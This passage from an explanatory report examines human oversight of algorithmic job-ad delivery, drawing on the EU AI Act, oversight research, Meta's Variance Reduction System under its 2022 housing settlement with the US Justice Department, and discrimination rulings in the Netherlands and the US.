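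The recruiter can learn almost nothing about skew from one viewer. If the eligible audience is half men and the ad's audience is 60% men, the next viewer is only 1.2 times as likely to be a man as under balanced delivery. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the recruiter would have to count about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which is a different job from judging them one by one. Judging each impression in a campaign of 45,000 would also take more than 60 hours at five seconds each, and would still leave out the auctions that the ad lost.

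*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. Its example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The paper treats fairness between groups as something to monitor in data combined over days or weeks. Unlike the radiologist, who can compare the report with the scan, a recruiter has nothing to compare a single ad impression with.

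Reviewing individual decisions is more useful with a screening tool, because a recruiter who doesn't know whether the tool is biased can reinstate a well-qualified applicant it rejected. The recruiter would still have to compare rejection rates across groups to detect bias.

### Approving, watching and deciding

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common roles for people. They can approve each decision ("in the loop"), monitor the system and step in on exceptions ("on the loop"), or set objectives and review overall performance ("over the loop").

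Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this talk of loops hides a causal difference. Some systems need a person's approval to act, while others carry on unless a person intervenes. The campaign needs the employer's approval once, to launch. After that, the ad keeps running even if the recruiter goes on holiday, and the employer can intervene only on the campaign as a whole.

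Timing also limits what the switch can do. Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time from periodic review, which can change later decisions but not those already made. Reading a delivery report is periodic review, so it can't change which impressions were already bought.

The employer has the most freedom before launch, when it can still choose the platform, the goal and how much to spend on other ways of recruiting. The employer fully controls these decisions, but an overseer who joins after launch to read reports is too late to influence them.

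Even interpreting the totals requires a view about what would be fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that under Article 14, overseers are expected to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs, and raises the question of whether a deployer's overseer would be bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. The answer could matter a good deal, because in the earlier example the garage's audience was clearly skewed compared with local adults but hardly skewed compared with the users who were online.

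### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the system, the risk and the possible remedies.
- **Causal power:** the ability to change the system or its effects.
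- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine.
- **Fitting intentions:** a real wish to reduce the risk.

How much of each an overseer needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that recommends university applicants might only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

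Self-control is probably the garage's smallest concern, since reading a daily report is much easier than watching a control panel. The recruiter's intentions could be a bigger problem. If the garage judges its recruiter on the cost per applicant, the recruiter has a reason to keep a cheap, skewed campaign running. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a human resources manager who must prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates to interview. The garage can deal with this itself by changing how it judges the recruiter or by having someone else oversee the campaign, but it depends on the platform for the missing knowledge and power.

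Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give an overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Whether an option is real depends on what the overseer wants to do with it. Pausing an ad campaign stops spending on a skewed audience, but it is a pseudo-option if the overseer wants to reach women. Changing the picture falls in between, because its effect is real but unpredictable.

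### Article 14, ability by ability

The table applies the list of overseers' abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act to an employer running the mechanic ad, assuming the employer is the deployer.

| Ability | For the advertiser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Partly available | The platform explains the auction in general terms and reports totals, but doesn't say how delivery usually differs between groups |
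| Stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it | Available | This takes training and a habit of checking, not access to the model |
| Interpret its output correctly | Partly available | The report covers age, gender and location, but not race or the make-up of the eligible audience |
| Decide not to use it | Available | The employer can withhold the ad and recruit in other ways |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Absent | The employer never sees individual decisions, and can't take back an impression or win a lost auction afterwards |
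| Stop it | Partly available | The employer can pause its own campaign, but not the delivery system |

The missing ability, overriding an output, is the one people usually associate with human oversight. Its absence wouldn't necessarily put the platform in breach of Article 14. The platform could rightly argue that letting advertisers override single impressions would be pointless. An employer would find it far more useful to be able to override the overall distribution, for example through the per-group minimum share suggested earlier.

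Over-reliance also takes a different form in advertising than with a screening tool, where it means accepting a bad recommendation. An advertiser receives no recommendations about individual viewers, so it is more likely to over-rely by assuming that an ad open to everyone is reaching everyone, or that a cheap campaign is a good one. Training can correct those assumptions fairly easily, but it won't teach the advertiser what to do next.

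Sterz and colleagues connect most of the list to their own conditions. Understanding and interpreting a system require knowledge, and overriding or stopping it requires power and self-control. They find little in the text about intentions and criticise the list for not mentioning a system's inputs. That omission matters in advertising because even an employer with a perfect report on its audience would not know which records of users' behaviour led the platform to choose those people.

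### When people do have the power to override

Research on people who already have the final say gives reasons to doubt that oversight would work if platforms gave advertisers more access, though the table might suggest it would.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares what 41 policy documents expect of people with the evidence on how people behave. The paper finds that people often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several parts of the US frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations did not reliably help,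 and in some studies it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Some evidence is positive. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His review therefore provides little evidence about how well people read totals, which is the kind of oversight an advertiser can attempt.

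An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran it in Italy and Germany in 2023:

1. They recruited 528 people as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay.
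2. They trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both facts out.
3. They asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to choose between 12 pairs of applicants, either to hire or to lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

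The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They could ignore the AI, and the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

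Lack of access can't explain this result, because the professionals could see each applicant, knew that the generic model took gender into account, and could reject its advice every time. They also didn't follow the advice blindly. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were reluctant to rely on AI and overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

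A weak influence on each choice was therefore enough to reverse the gender bias across the more than 5,700 choices made by the group that used the generic model. Someone making 12 of those choices would have had little chance of noticing. In that respect, the overseers were in much the same position as an advertiser looking at single impressions, although they had far more power than the advertiser.

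The experiment was artificial in some ways. The payments were small, averaging about €6 for HR professionals and €4.40 for bankers. Most participants would also have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory model, so the payments worked against fairness. But employers may create similar pressures. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which an employer could provide without the vendor's help.

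EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the study, recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Ad platforms already give advertisers something like this for gender, so in this one respect an advertiser may be better placed than the professionals in the experiment.

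Broader research points the same way. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026) cites a review of over 100 studies, which found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. This doesn't mean that adding a person usually makes an AI system worse, because where the person was the better of the two, the combination could still have beaten the AI. But the review found losses where the AI alone outperformed the people and gains where it did not. Organisations often buy AI because they expect it to outperform their staff, so they may be asking for oversight where it is least likely to improve performance.

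### Why assign someone anyway?

The duty to assign an overseer still has value despite these limits. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight only happens if an organisation designates people, trains them and gives them a defined role. The Dutch survey described earlier, in which employers hardly checked their recruitment platforms for fairness, suggests what happens otherwise.

The US state agency that advertised help for small businesses shows what an attentive overseer can achieve. It had a target to compare its results with from the start, and it later demanded better data from future contractors. Neither required access to Google's model. But the agency was working with researchers, and an employer that appoints an overseer only because the law requires it may be less thorough.

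At the garage, an overseer could choose the campaign's goal and write down why, save the reports and the date of each change, and stop the ad if something looked wrong. They could also handle complaints. If a local college told the garage that none of its female trainees had seen the vacancy, that alone would prove little, but an overseer who had kept the reports could check whether few women had seen the ad anywhere, and could offer to send the vacancy to the college. Without a named overseer, the complaint might go to a receptionist who knew nothing about ad delivery.

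Writing down who does what can also reveal gaps. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting oversight and tried it on four uses of AI, including hiring. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that neither of two official overseers would act because responsibility was split between them. The same could easily happen between a garage and its marketing agency if the garage assumes the agency is watching the gender figures and the agency watches only the cost per click.

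### Does a named overseer give false assurance?

Green mainly objects that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems look safe, so governments adopt tools that they would otherwise have to improve or reject. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided that they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because judges have no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to affect any sentence, and if it is allowed to, their discretion hasn't removed the court's worries about errors, bias and due process.

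Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

In advertising, for example, an employer could show a regulator a trained overseer, a folder of weekly reports and a working pause button, and the regulator might conclude that the employer had the risk under control. Yet none of these would have shown the ad to more women. If the regulator also left the platform alone because of them, the duty would have done harm.

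Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. A city council advertising for bus drivers might manage this if the platform supplied the evidence, but the process would be disproportionate for a garage with one vacancy.

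The objection is a convincing reason not to treat an overseer as a substitute for a better system, but it doesn't show that employers would do better without one. An employer could reduce the danger by recording what its overseer couldn't check. A note such as "22% women, eligible audience unknown, race unknown, picture changed on Tuesday with little effect" is less reassuring than a signed form, but it gives a regulator more help in deciding whether to question the platform.

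### Oversight before the system runs

If an overseer can't usefully review each decision and learns about the pattern too late, the remaining option is to act earlier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she checked every reply, but if she only reviewed its general patterns from time to time, she could miss breaches of commitments that matter to her, such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

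Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It sets out rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then revises the agenda for the next run. They present this as an addition to monitoring, since the agenda also determines when she has to step in. They argue that the proposal is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

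The proposal is about agents, but ad delivery also involves thousands of small decisions that matter mainly in combination. An employer could adopt part of the proposal today. For example, the garage could decide before launch to check the report once the ad has reached 500 people, and to pause the campaign if fewer than 30% of them are women. If the system were delivering the ad to an audience of 40% women, chance alone would almost never trigger that rule, while an audience of 96% men certainly would. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a busy recruiter to dismiss a skewed report by assuming that more men were online that week.

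The garage can't give the system its values, which is the more important part. Baum and colleagues draw on an existing theory of human control, in which a system "tracks" a person's reason if changing that reason would change the system's behavior. Suppose the garage's owner begins the year caring only about cheap clicks and later decides to build a mixed workforce. None of the goals Meta offers expresses this change, so with the same settings the ad would go to the same people. The system tracks the owner's wish for clicks but not the wish for a mixed workforce.

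Revising the agenda after each run also assumes that the next run will use much the same system. Baum and Laux point out that the provider keeps operating and updating the system throughout the deployer's cycle of planning, use and inspection. The garage could learn from one campaign which picture and budget reached more women, but Meta could then change the delivery model before the next vacancy.

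## What happens when the vendor is made to fix the problem?

Meta has already changed its delivery model once to make audiences more balanced, after the US government sued it. In January 2023 it began running the Variance Reduction System (VRS) on US housing ads. VRS adjusts bids to bring an ad's audience closer to its eligible audience. Advertisers did not have to design or operate it, so the case shows what a vendor can do about skew by itself.

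### The settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads in 2018 and charged the company with discrimination in 2019. The Justice Department took over the case, then sued Meta and settled with it on the same day in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the government objected to three parts of Meta's system: the targeting options it offered, a tool that built audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery algorithm. It alleged that Meta designed its algorithms to rely on characteristics such as race and sex, and that the algorithms also affected groups unequally. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court never ruled on the allegations.

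Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed at the time. It also had to stop using the audience tool for housing ads and build VRS. The two sides had until December 2022 to agree on how much VRS would reduce skew. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government could go back to court. That threat was probably a stronger incentive for Meta than the penalty. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension, and the settlement ran until 27 June 2026.

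Meta had already tried a narrower fix after a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, when it replaced the audience tool with a version that ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Imana and colleagues cite a later audit that found demographic bias in the new version too. Data about people's behaviour can carry much the same information, so removing those inputs may change little. The 2022 settlement instead set targets for who sees the ads and left the method largely to Meta.

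### How VRS shifts an audience

Meta needs a baseline to correct an audience. The settlement defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time, so someone who saw 600 ads counts twice as much as someone who saw 300. This is close to the mix of people who were online while the ad ran, which is the baseline that best isolates delivery in the garage example.

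Meta then calculates two ratios for each demographic group:

eligible ratio = all ads shown to eligible people in the group / all ads shown to the whole eligible audience

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

The settlement measures the gap between them as "variance", which here has nothing to do with the statistical measure of that name:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

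Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Removing it would require shifting one impression in ten from women to men. Meta calculates variance separately for gender and race, and divides race into Black, Hispanic, white and other.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the system uses these measurements:

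1. Before launch, Meta trains a model in a simulation. The model tries different bid adjustments and earns a reward when variance falls.
2. When a real campaign starts, Meta shows the ad a fixed number of times without adjusting anything.
3. It counts the viewers by gender and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. It estimates race with BISG, the surname-and-location method that outside auditors also use.
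4. It compares the result with the eligible ratio.
5. In the next round of auctions, the model decides for each potential viewer whether to change the ad's bid by applying a multiplier.
6. Meta measures the audience again after each round and adjusts its approach until the campaign ends.

In the earlier example, the mechanic ad could win auctions for women with a bid 25% higher, which VRS could produce with a multiplier of 1.25. VRS can also lower the bid in auctions for men. A multiplier of 0.85 would cut the ad's total value there from 0.22 to 8.50 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.19, and the ad would lose to the rival at 0.20. In a campaign that already reaches some women, either adjustment reduces the variance, but only raising the bid for women shows the ad to more of them.

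Meta trained the model to reduce variance whatever its cause. As the vendor, Meta can measure the result every few impressions and change the bids directly, so it doesn't need to know the cause, which an employer can rarely determine.

The model works from summaries of the content and ads each person has interacted with, and doesn't receive any individual's sex, age or race. The government had accused Meta of relying on protected characteristics in its algorithms, so a correction that used them openly might have invited the same objection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those characteristics directly.

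Small campaigns are harder to correct. Meta gives the example of a system that measures after every 15 impressions. An ad with 15,000 impressions gives it 1,000 chances to find an approach that works, while an ad with 150 gives it ten. Measuring more often would help, but would make people's privacy harder to protect. An impression may also improve the balance by race while worsening it by gender.

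Meta could not balance every ad, so the parties set targets for the share of ads that had to fall within a limit, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed in a letter to the court. By the end of 2023, 81% of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance of at most 10% by race, and 91.7% had to meet the same limit by gender. This limit leaves a fair amount of room, since an ad with an eligible audience split evenly between men and women could show 60% of its impressions to men and still meet it.

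### Does it work?

Imana and colleagues ran what they describe as the first fully independent test. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and they expected several of them to skew without a correction. They could not use real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to declare them and might have rejected the undeclared copies.

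Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers aimed each one at 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Six ads, tested for both race and gender on three audiences, gave 36 pairs.

Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. The gender results are weaker evidence of VRS's effect, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without it.

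The baseline is the weak point because only Meta knows the real eligible ratio. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that VRS had treated, which gave 42% Black and 45% men. This method is partly circular. If VRS had pulled every ad to 42% Black when the true baseline was 50%, the treated ads would still have matched their own average almost perfectly.

A separate check makes such a large error less likely. Meta matches uploaded names to real accounts, and it found more matches for some groups than for others. About 43% of the matched accounts belonged to Black users and 45% to men, close to the estimates. The agreement could be partly luck, because Meta gives these numbers only as ranges and they count people equally, while the settlement weights people by ads seen.

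The researchers also tested whether VRS works as well on job and credit ads, using only the hair product ad on three audiences. Meta had extended VRS to job and credit ads in the US by October 2023, and planned to extend it to housing and job ads in Canada that month, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). No court had required these extensions.

| How the advertiser declared the ad | Black users' share of impressions |
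|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| As a job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| As a housing ad | 43–44% |

Measured against the estimated baseline of 42%, the job and credit versions stayed above the 10% limit, though they would have been within it if the true baseline were 50%. The difference between the housing version and the other two does not depend on the baseline, because all three had the same kind of audience. Meta seems to have corrected ads much more strongly where it had legal targets. If the employer with the mechanic ad was recruiting in the US, it would therefore have received the weaker correction.

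Declaring an ad as housing turns on VRS. Meta also removes inputs that use protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, so the test may have measured both changes together. But delivery shifted only slightly for job and credit ads, which also have those inputs removed. This suggests that VRS's bid adjustments caused most of the shift in the housing version.

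### Who pays for the balance?

Across the 36 pairs, Imana and colleagues found that VRS also reduced the number of people reached by 9.82% on average and raised the advertiser's cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. The two figures largely reflect the same effect, because every ad had the same $20 budget.

Meta gives a more reassuring account, saying that its multipliers "do not necessarily change how much advertisers pay for a given ad", because the final price also depends on competing ads and other factors. Even if this is true of each auction, the average cost could still rise. A higher bid wins auctions that the ad would otherwise have lost, and showing the ad to the people in those auctions costs more if other advertisers also want to reach them.

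Some extra cost may therefore be unavoidable, but it is harder to defend when nobody gains from it. Suppose an ad would normally reach 800 men and 400 women, each once, from an evenly split eligible audience. VRS could reach balance by showing the ad to 600 of each, or by cutting the number of men to 400 and leaving the number of women unchanged. The variance falls to zero either way, but the second option reaches 400 fewer men without reaching any more women. This is called levelling down, and the settlement didn't forbid it.

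Imana and colleagues found signs of levelling down in their six pairs of hair product ads. In four pairs, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups compared. In another, the ad reached substantially fewer people in one group without reaching correspondingly more in the other. They later corrected an error in their figures for men, which they say did not affect their conclusions. Six pairs of one ad are too few to show how common levelling down is, but they show that Meta's system could meet the settlement's definition of balance by levelling down.

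To find out whether a cheaper correction was possible, the researchers compared VRS with budget splitting. In each of 36 comparisons, they ran one $20 campaign with VRS and four separate $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women for the same money.

This is good evidence that the losses under VRS were larger than necessary. It is weaker evidence that budget splitting would meet the settlement's targets, because the main results concern reach and cost, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. The researchers also knew each person's race from voter records. Most advertisers don't have that information, and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta could split the budget for them using the race estimates it uses in VRS, and it already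 offers tools that divide a campaign's budget automatically.

### Loopholes in the targets

The settlement's variance metric counts impressions rather than people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance if the eligible audience is evenly split. Nothing suggests that Meta delivers ads this way, but the company could improve its figures by repeatedly showing an ad to the few women it already reaches. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach instead.

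The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight. If 81% of ads must be within the limit for race, Meta may choose which 19% to leave out. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect using 32,867 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes figures for those. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, so a platform that exempted them could meet its target while leaving those impressions uncorrected.

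This calculation shows what the settlement permitted, and there is no evidence that Meta did it. VRS should work best on large campaigns, which give it more rounds to adjust, so the ads that miss the limit by accident are more likely to be small. Meta would have had to exempt large ones on purpose. Housing ads may also be distributed differently from political ads, although Imana and colleagues say that other data from Meta is consistent with the two distributions being similar.

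Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the non-profit Upturn, that VRS also ignores combinations of characteristics. An ad shown only to white men and Black women, in equal numbers, could look perfectly balanced by race and by gender even though no Black men or white women saw it.

Meta objects to the measure for a different reason. The baseline, which Meta says it agreed with the government, takes no account of how interested people are. If one group cares much less about a certain kind of job, balanced delivery may replace ads its members would have found more useful. Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023), who work at Meta, acknowledge in their paper on VRS that many definitions of fairness could apply to personalised ads. The objection has some merit, but Meta infers interest from clicks, which partly reflect what it has chosen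 to show people before.

### What the outside reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse and paid for its work, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The table shows the targets for housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), issued in October, and its June report of the same name.

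| Share of ads within the limit | Target from end of 2023 | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Gender, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions each group received, the corresponding figures for the eligible audience, and its calculation of variance. Guidehouse repeated the calculation and got the same results. It had no data on individual viewers, so it also created artificial data to test how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added up impressions.

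These checks found two problems. Guidehouse reported in June 2024 that Meta had left some ads out of the calculation because advertisers had placed them in both housing and another category, such as employment. After looking further into the tests on artificial data, Meta had also discovered that a fault had made some of its samples of the eligible audience too small. Guidehouse estimated the effect of both problems and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

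Guidehouse had only the numbers Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that it ran no test ads, which limited its ability to confirm that the impressions had gone to the groups Meta reported. It also received no cost data, so it could not have noticed that VRS made ads more expensive. It did have impression counts for each ad, which should have been enough to check whether Meta was exempting the largest campaigns, a check Imana and colleagues recommend.

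The race figures also depend on how accurately Meta estimates race. Guidehouse found that the results changed with the probability threshold Meta uses to assign people to a racial group, and accepted Meta's choice of 50% because it matches common practice. But BISG was inaccurate at the same threshold in the earlier test on North Carolina voters, so some ads that appeared to be within the limit may have exceeded it. Meta would still have met its targets, because the parties had agreed to use this method.

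The settlement let Guidehouse request any further information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and let the court settle disputes. These powers could have supported a broader review, but the targets did not cover cost, the number of people reached or job ads.

### What advertisers were not told

VRS changed bids for individual viewers, used estimates of race, and compared each audience with the correct pool of users, none of which advertisers could do. Meta says much of its work on the problem took several years, so the task wasn't easy even for the vendor. But a landlord could have worked on it for just as long without making progress, because Meta doesn't let advertisers see or change the numbers involved.

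Advertisers bore the extra cost. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta doesn't tell them what multiplier it applied, how VRS affected their campaign or how much it added to the cost. A landlord whose costs rose by 12% might therefore blame the season, a new competitor or a poor photograph.

The silence also makes it harder for advertisers to learn from their own campaigns. Suppose a garage replaces a picture of a man at work with one of a mixed team, and its next audience includes more women. The new picture may have helped, or VRS may have raised the bids for showing the ad to women. If the garage then uses the picture in a campaign on a platform without such a system, it might get a very different result.

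To run VRS, Meta has to calculate the make-up of the eligible audience and estimate the racial mix of the people who saw the ad. Meta therefore had both figures for housing ads and passed them to Guidehouse with privacy protections. It left them out of advertisers' reports, where they are two of the main gaps.

Meta also expects that if fairness rules make advertising on its platforms more restrictive, advertisers will move to competitors without such rules. A settlement with one company can't solve that problem. Meta has a commercial interest in raising it, but the measured rise in costs makes the concern plausible. Even an advertiser with no objection to balanced audiences could leave if another platform reached more people for the same money.

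### After court oversight ended

The court could enforce the settlement only until 27 June 2026. As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether VRS still runs on housing ads or whether Meta still aims for the same targets.

Public information had become scarce well before then. Austin wrote in a December 2023 update that Meta would post the reviewer's reports as they came out, but the page has not been updated since. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024. About five more should have followed before the settlement expired. They may exist without being listed, because the department last updated its page in January 2025.

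Meta has some reason to keep VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement, although the government permanently gave up claims about Meta's conduct before then. Meta has also already built VRS and had chosen to use it on other kinds of ads. But no court can now penalise Meta for missing the settlement's targets. It could weaken the adjustments without switching VRS off, much as it seems to have done for job and credit ads.

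An advertiser could not tell from its own reports which of these had happened, because those reports never showed the adjustments. An outside researcher could find out by repeating the paired test, which needs only an ordinary advertiser's account, suitable voter records and a modest budget (the 72 ads in the main experiment cost at most $1,440). *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the data needed to compare new results with the old ones.

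## Who is answerable when neither side chose the outcome?

Repeating that paired test might show that delivery had become more skewed again, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for the skew. The employer wrote an ad for everyone, and the platform neither wrote the ad nor is hiring anybody. The first question in discrimination law is usually whether someone treated a person worse because of their sex or race, and here it may be that no one did.

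### Discrimination without intent

US and European law both partly address this problem. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful, regardless of intent, if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the defendant can't justify it. European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

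A claimant who doesn't have to prove intent must still identify a practice and the party responsible for it. The employer can reply that its practice was to advertise to all adults, and the platform can reply that it isn't the employer. A woman who would have applied for the mechanic job may not know she has a claim, because she never saw the ad.

In the US, she can also expect little help from the federal government. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) lists the recent changes. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools. In April, an executive order announced a policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations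 that receive federal money.

None of this changed the statutes. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, still allows disparate-impact claims, which applicants can bring without the government, and state laws may offer other legal options. But private claimants rarely have the resources that the Justice Department brought to its housing case against Meta, and under the current policy the department seems unlikely to bring another case based on unequal effects.

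### The Dutch finding against Meta

The most direct ruling on the delivery of job ads comes from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. On 18 February 2025 it found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, had brought the complaint with Global Witness.

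Global Witness extended its UK tests to the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to KVIA, a US television station. According to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and paid to run them on Facebook for about a week. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

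Those figures don't show whether predictions, rival bids or the mix of users caused the gap, but the complainants didn't have to prove the cause. Their figures raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut and, in the Institute's view, did not. That rule suits ad delivery because the company that has to explain the figures also holds the auction records.

According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use gender as an input and didn't dispute that this could encourage stereotyping. Dotto reported that the Institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its system. Bannor says this was the first time an equality body had confirmed that a big technology company has such a duty of care. The Institute did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had also found that Facebook showed the ads more to some age groups than others.

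No employer was a party to the complaint, since Global Witness had placed the ads itself. The decision therefore doesn't excuse employers. In a separate publication, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights explains that an employer is responsible when its recruitment software leads to discrimination.

The Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and it has no power to enforce them. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* nevertheless describes the decision as an order to change the algorithm. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. When the French equality body reached a conclusion similar to the Institute's in late 2025, it gave Meta three months to fix the problem.

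### Does Section 230 protect ad delivery?

In the US, platforms have a defence that employers don't. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Meta has argued that this protects it from claims about the ads it shows, because advertisers write them.

Two appeals courts rejected that argument in 2023. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, users claimed that Facebook's tools had let advertisers hide housing ads from people because of traits such as sex, race and family status. A federal appeals court held that the users were challenging something Facebook had built, so Section 230 did not apply. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeals court ruled similarly on a woman's claim that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. *Liapes* is the closer precedent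 for the mechanic ad because the complaint covered the delivery algorithm as well as the targeting tools.

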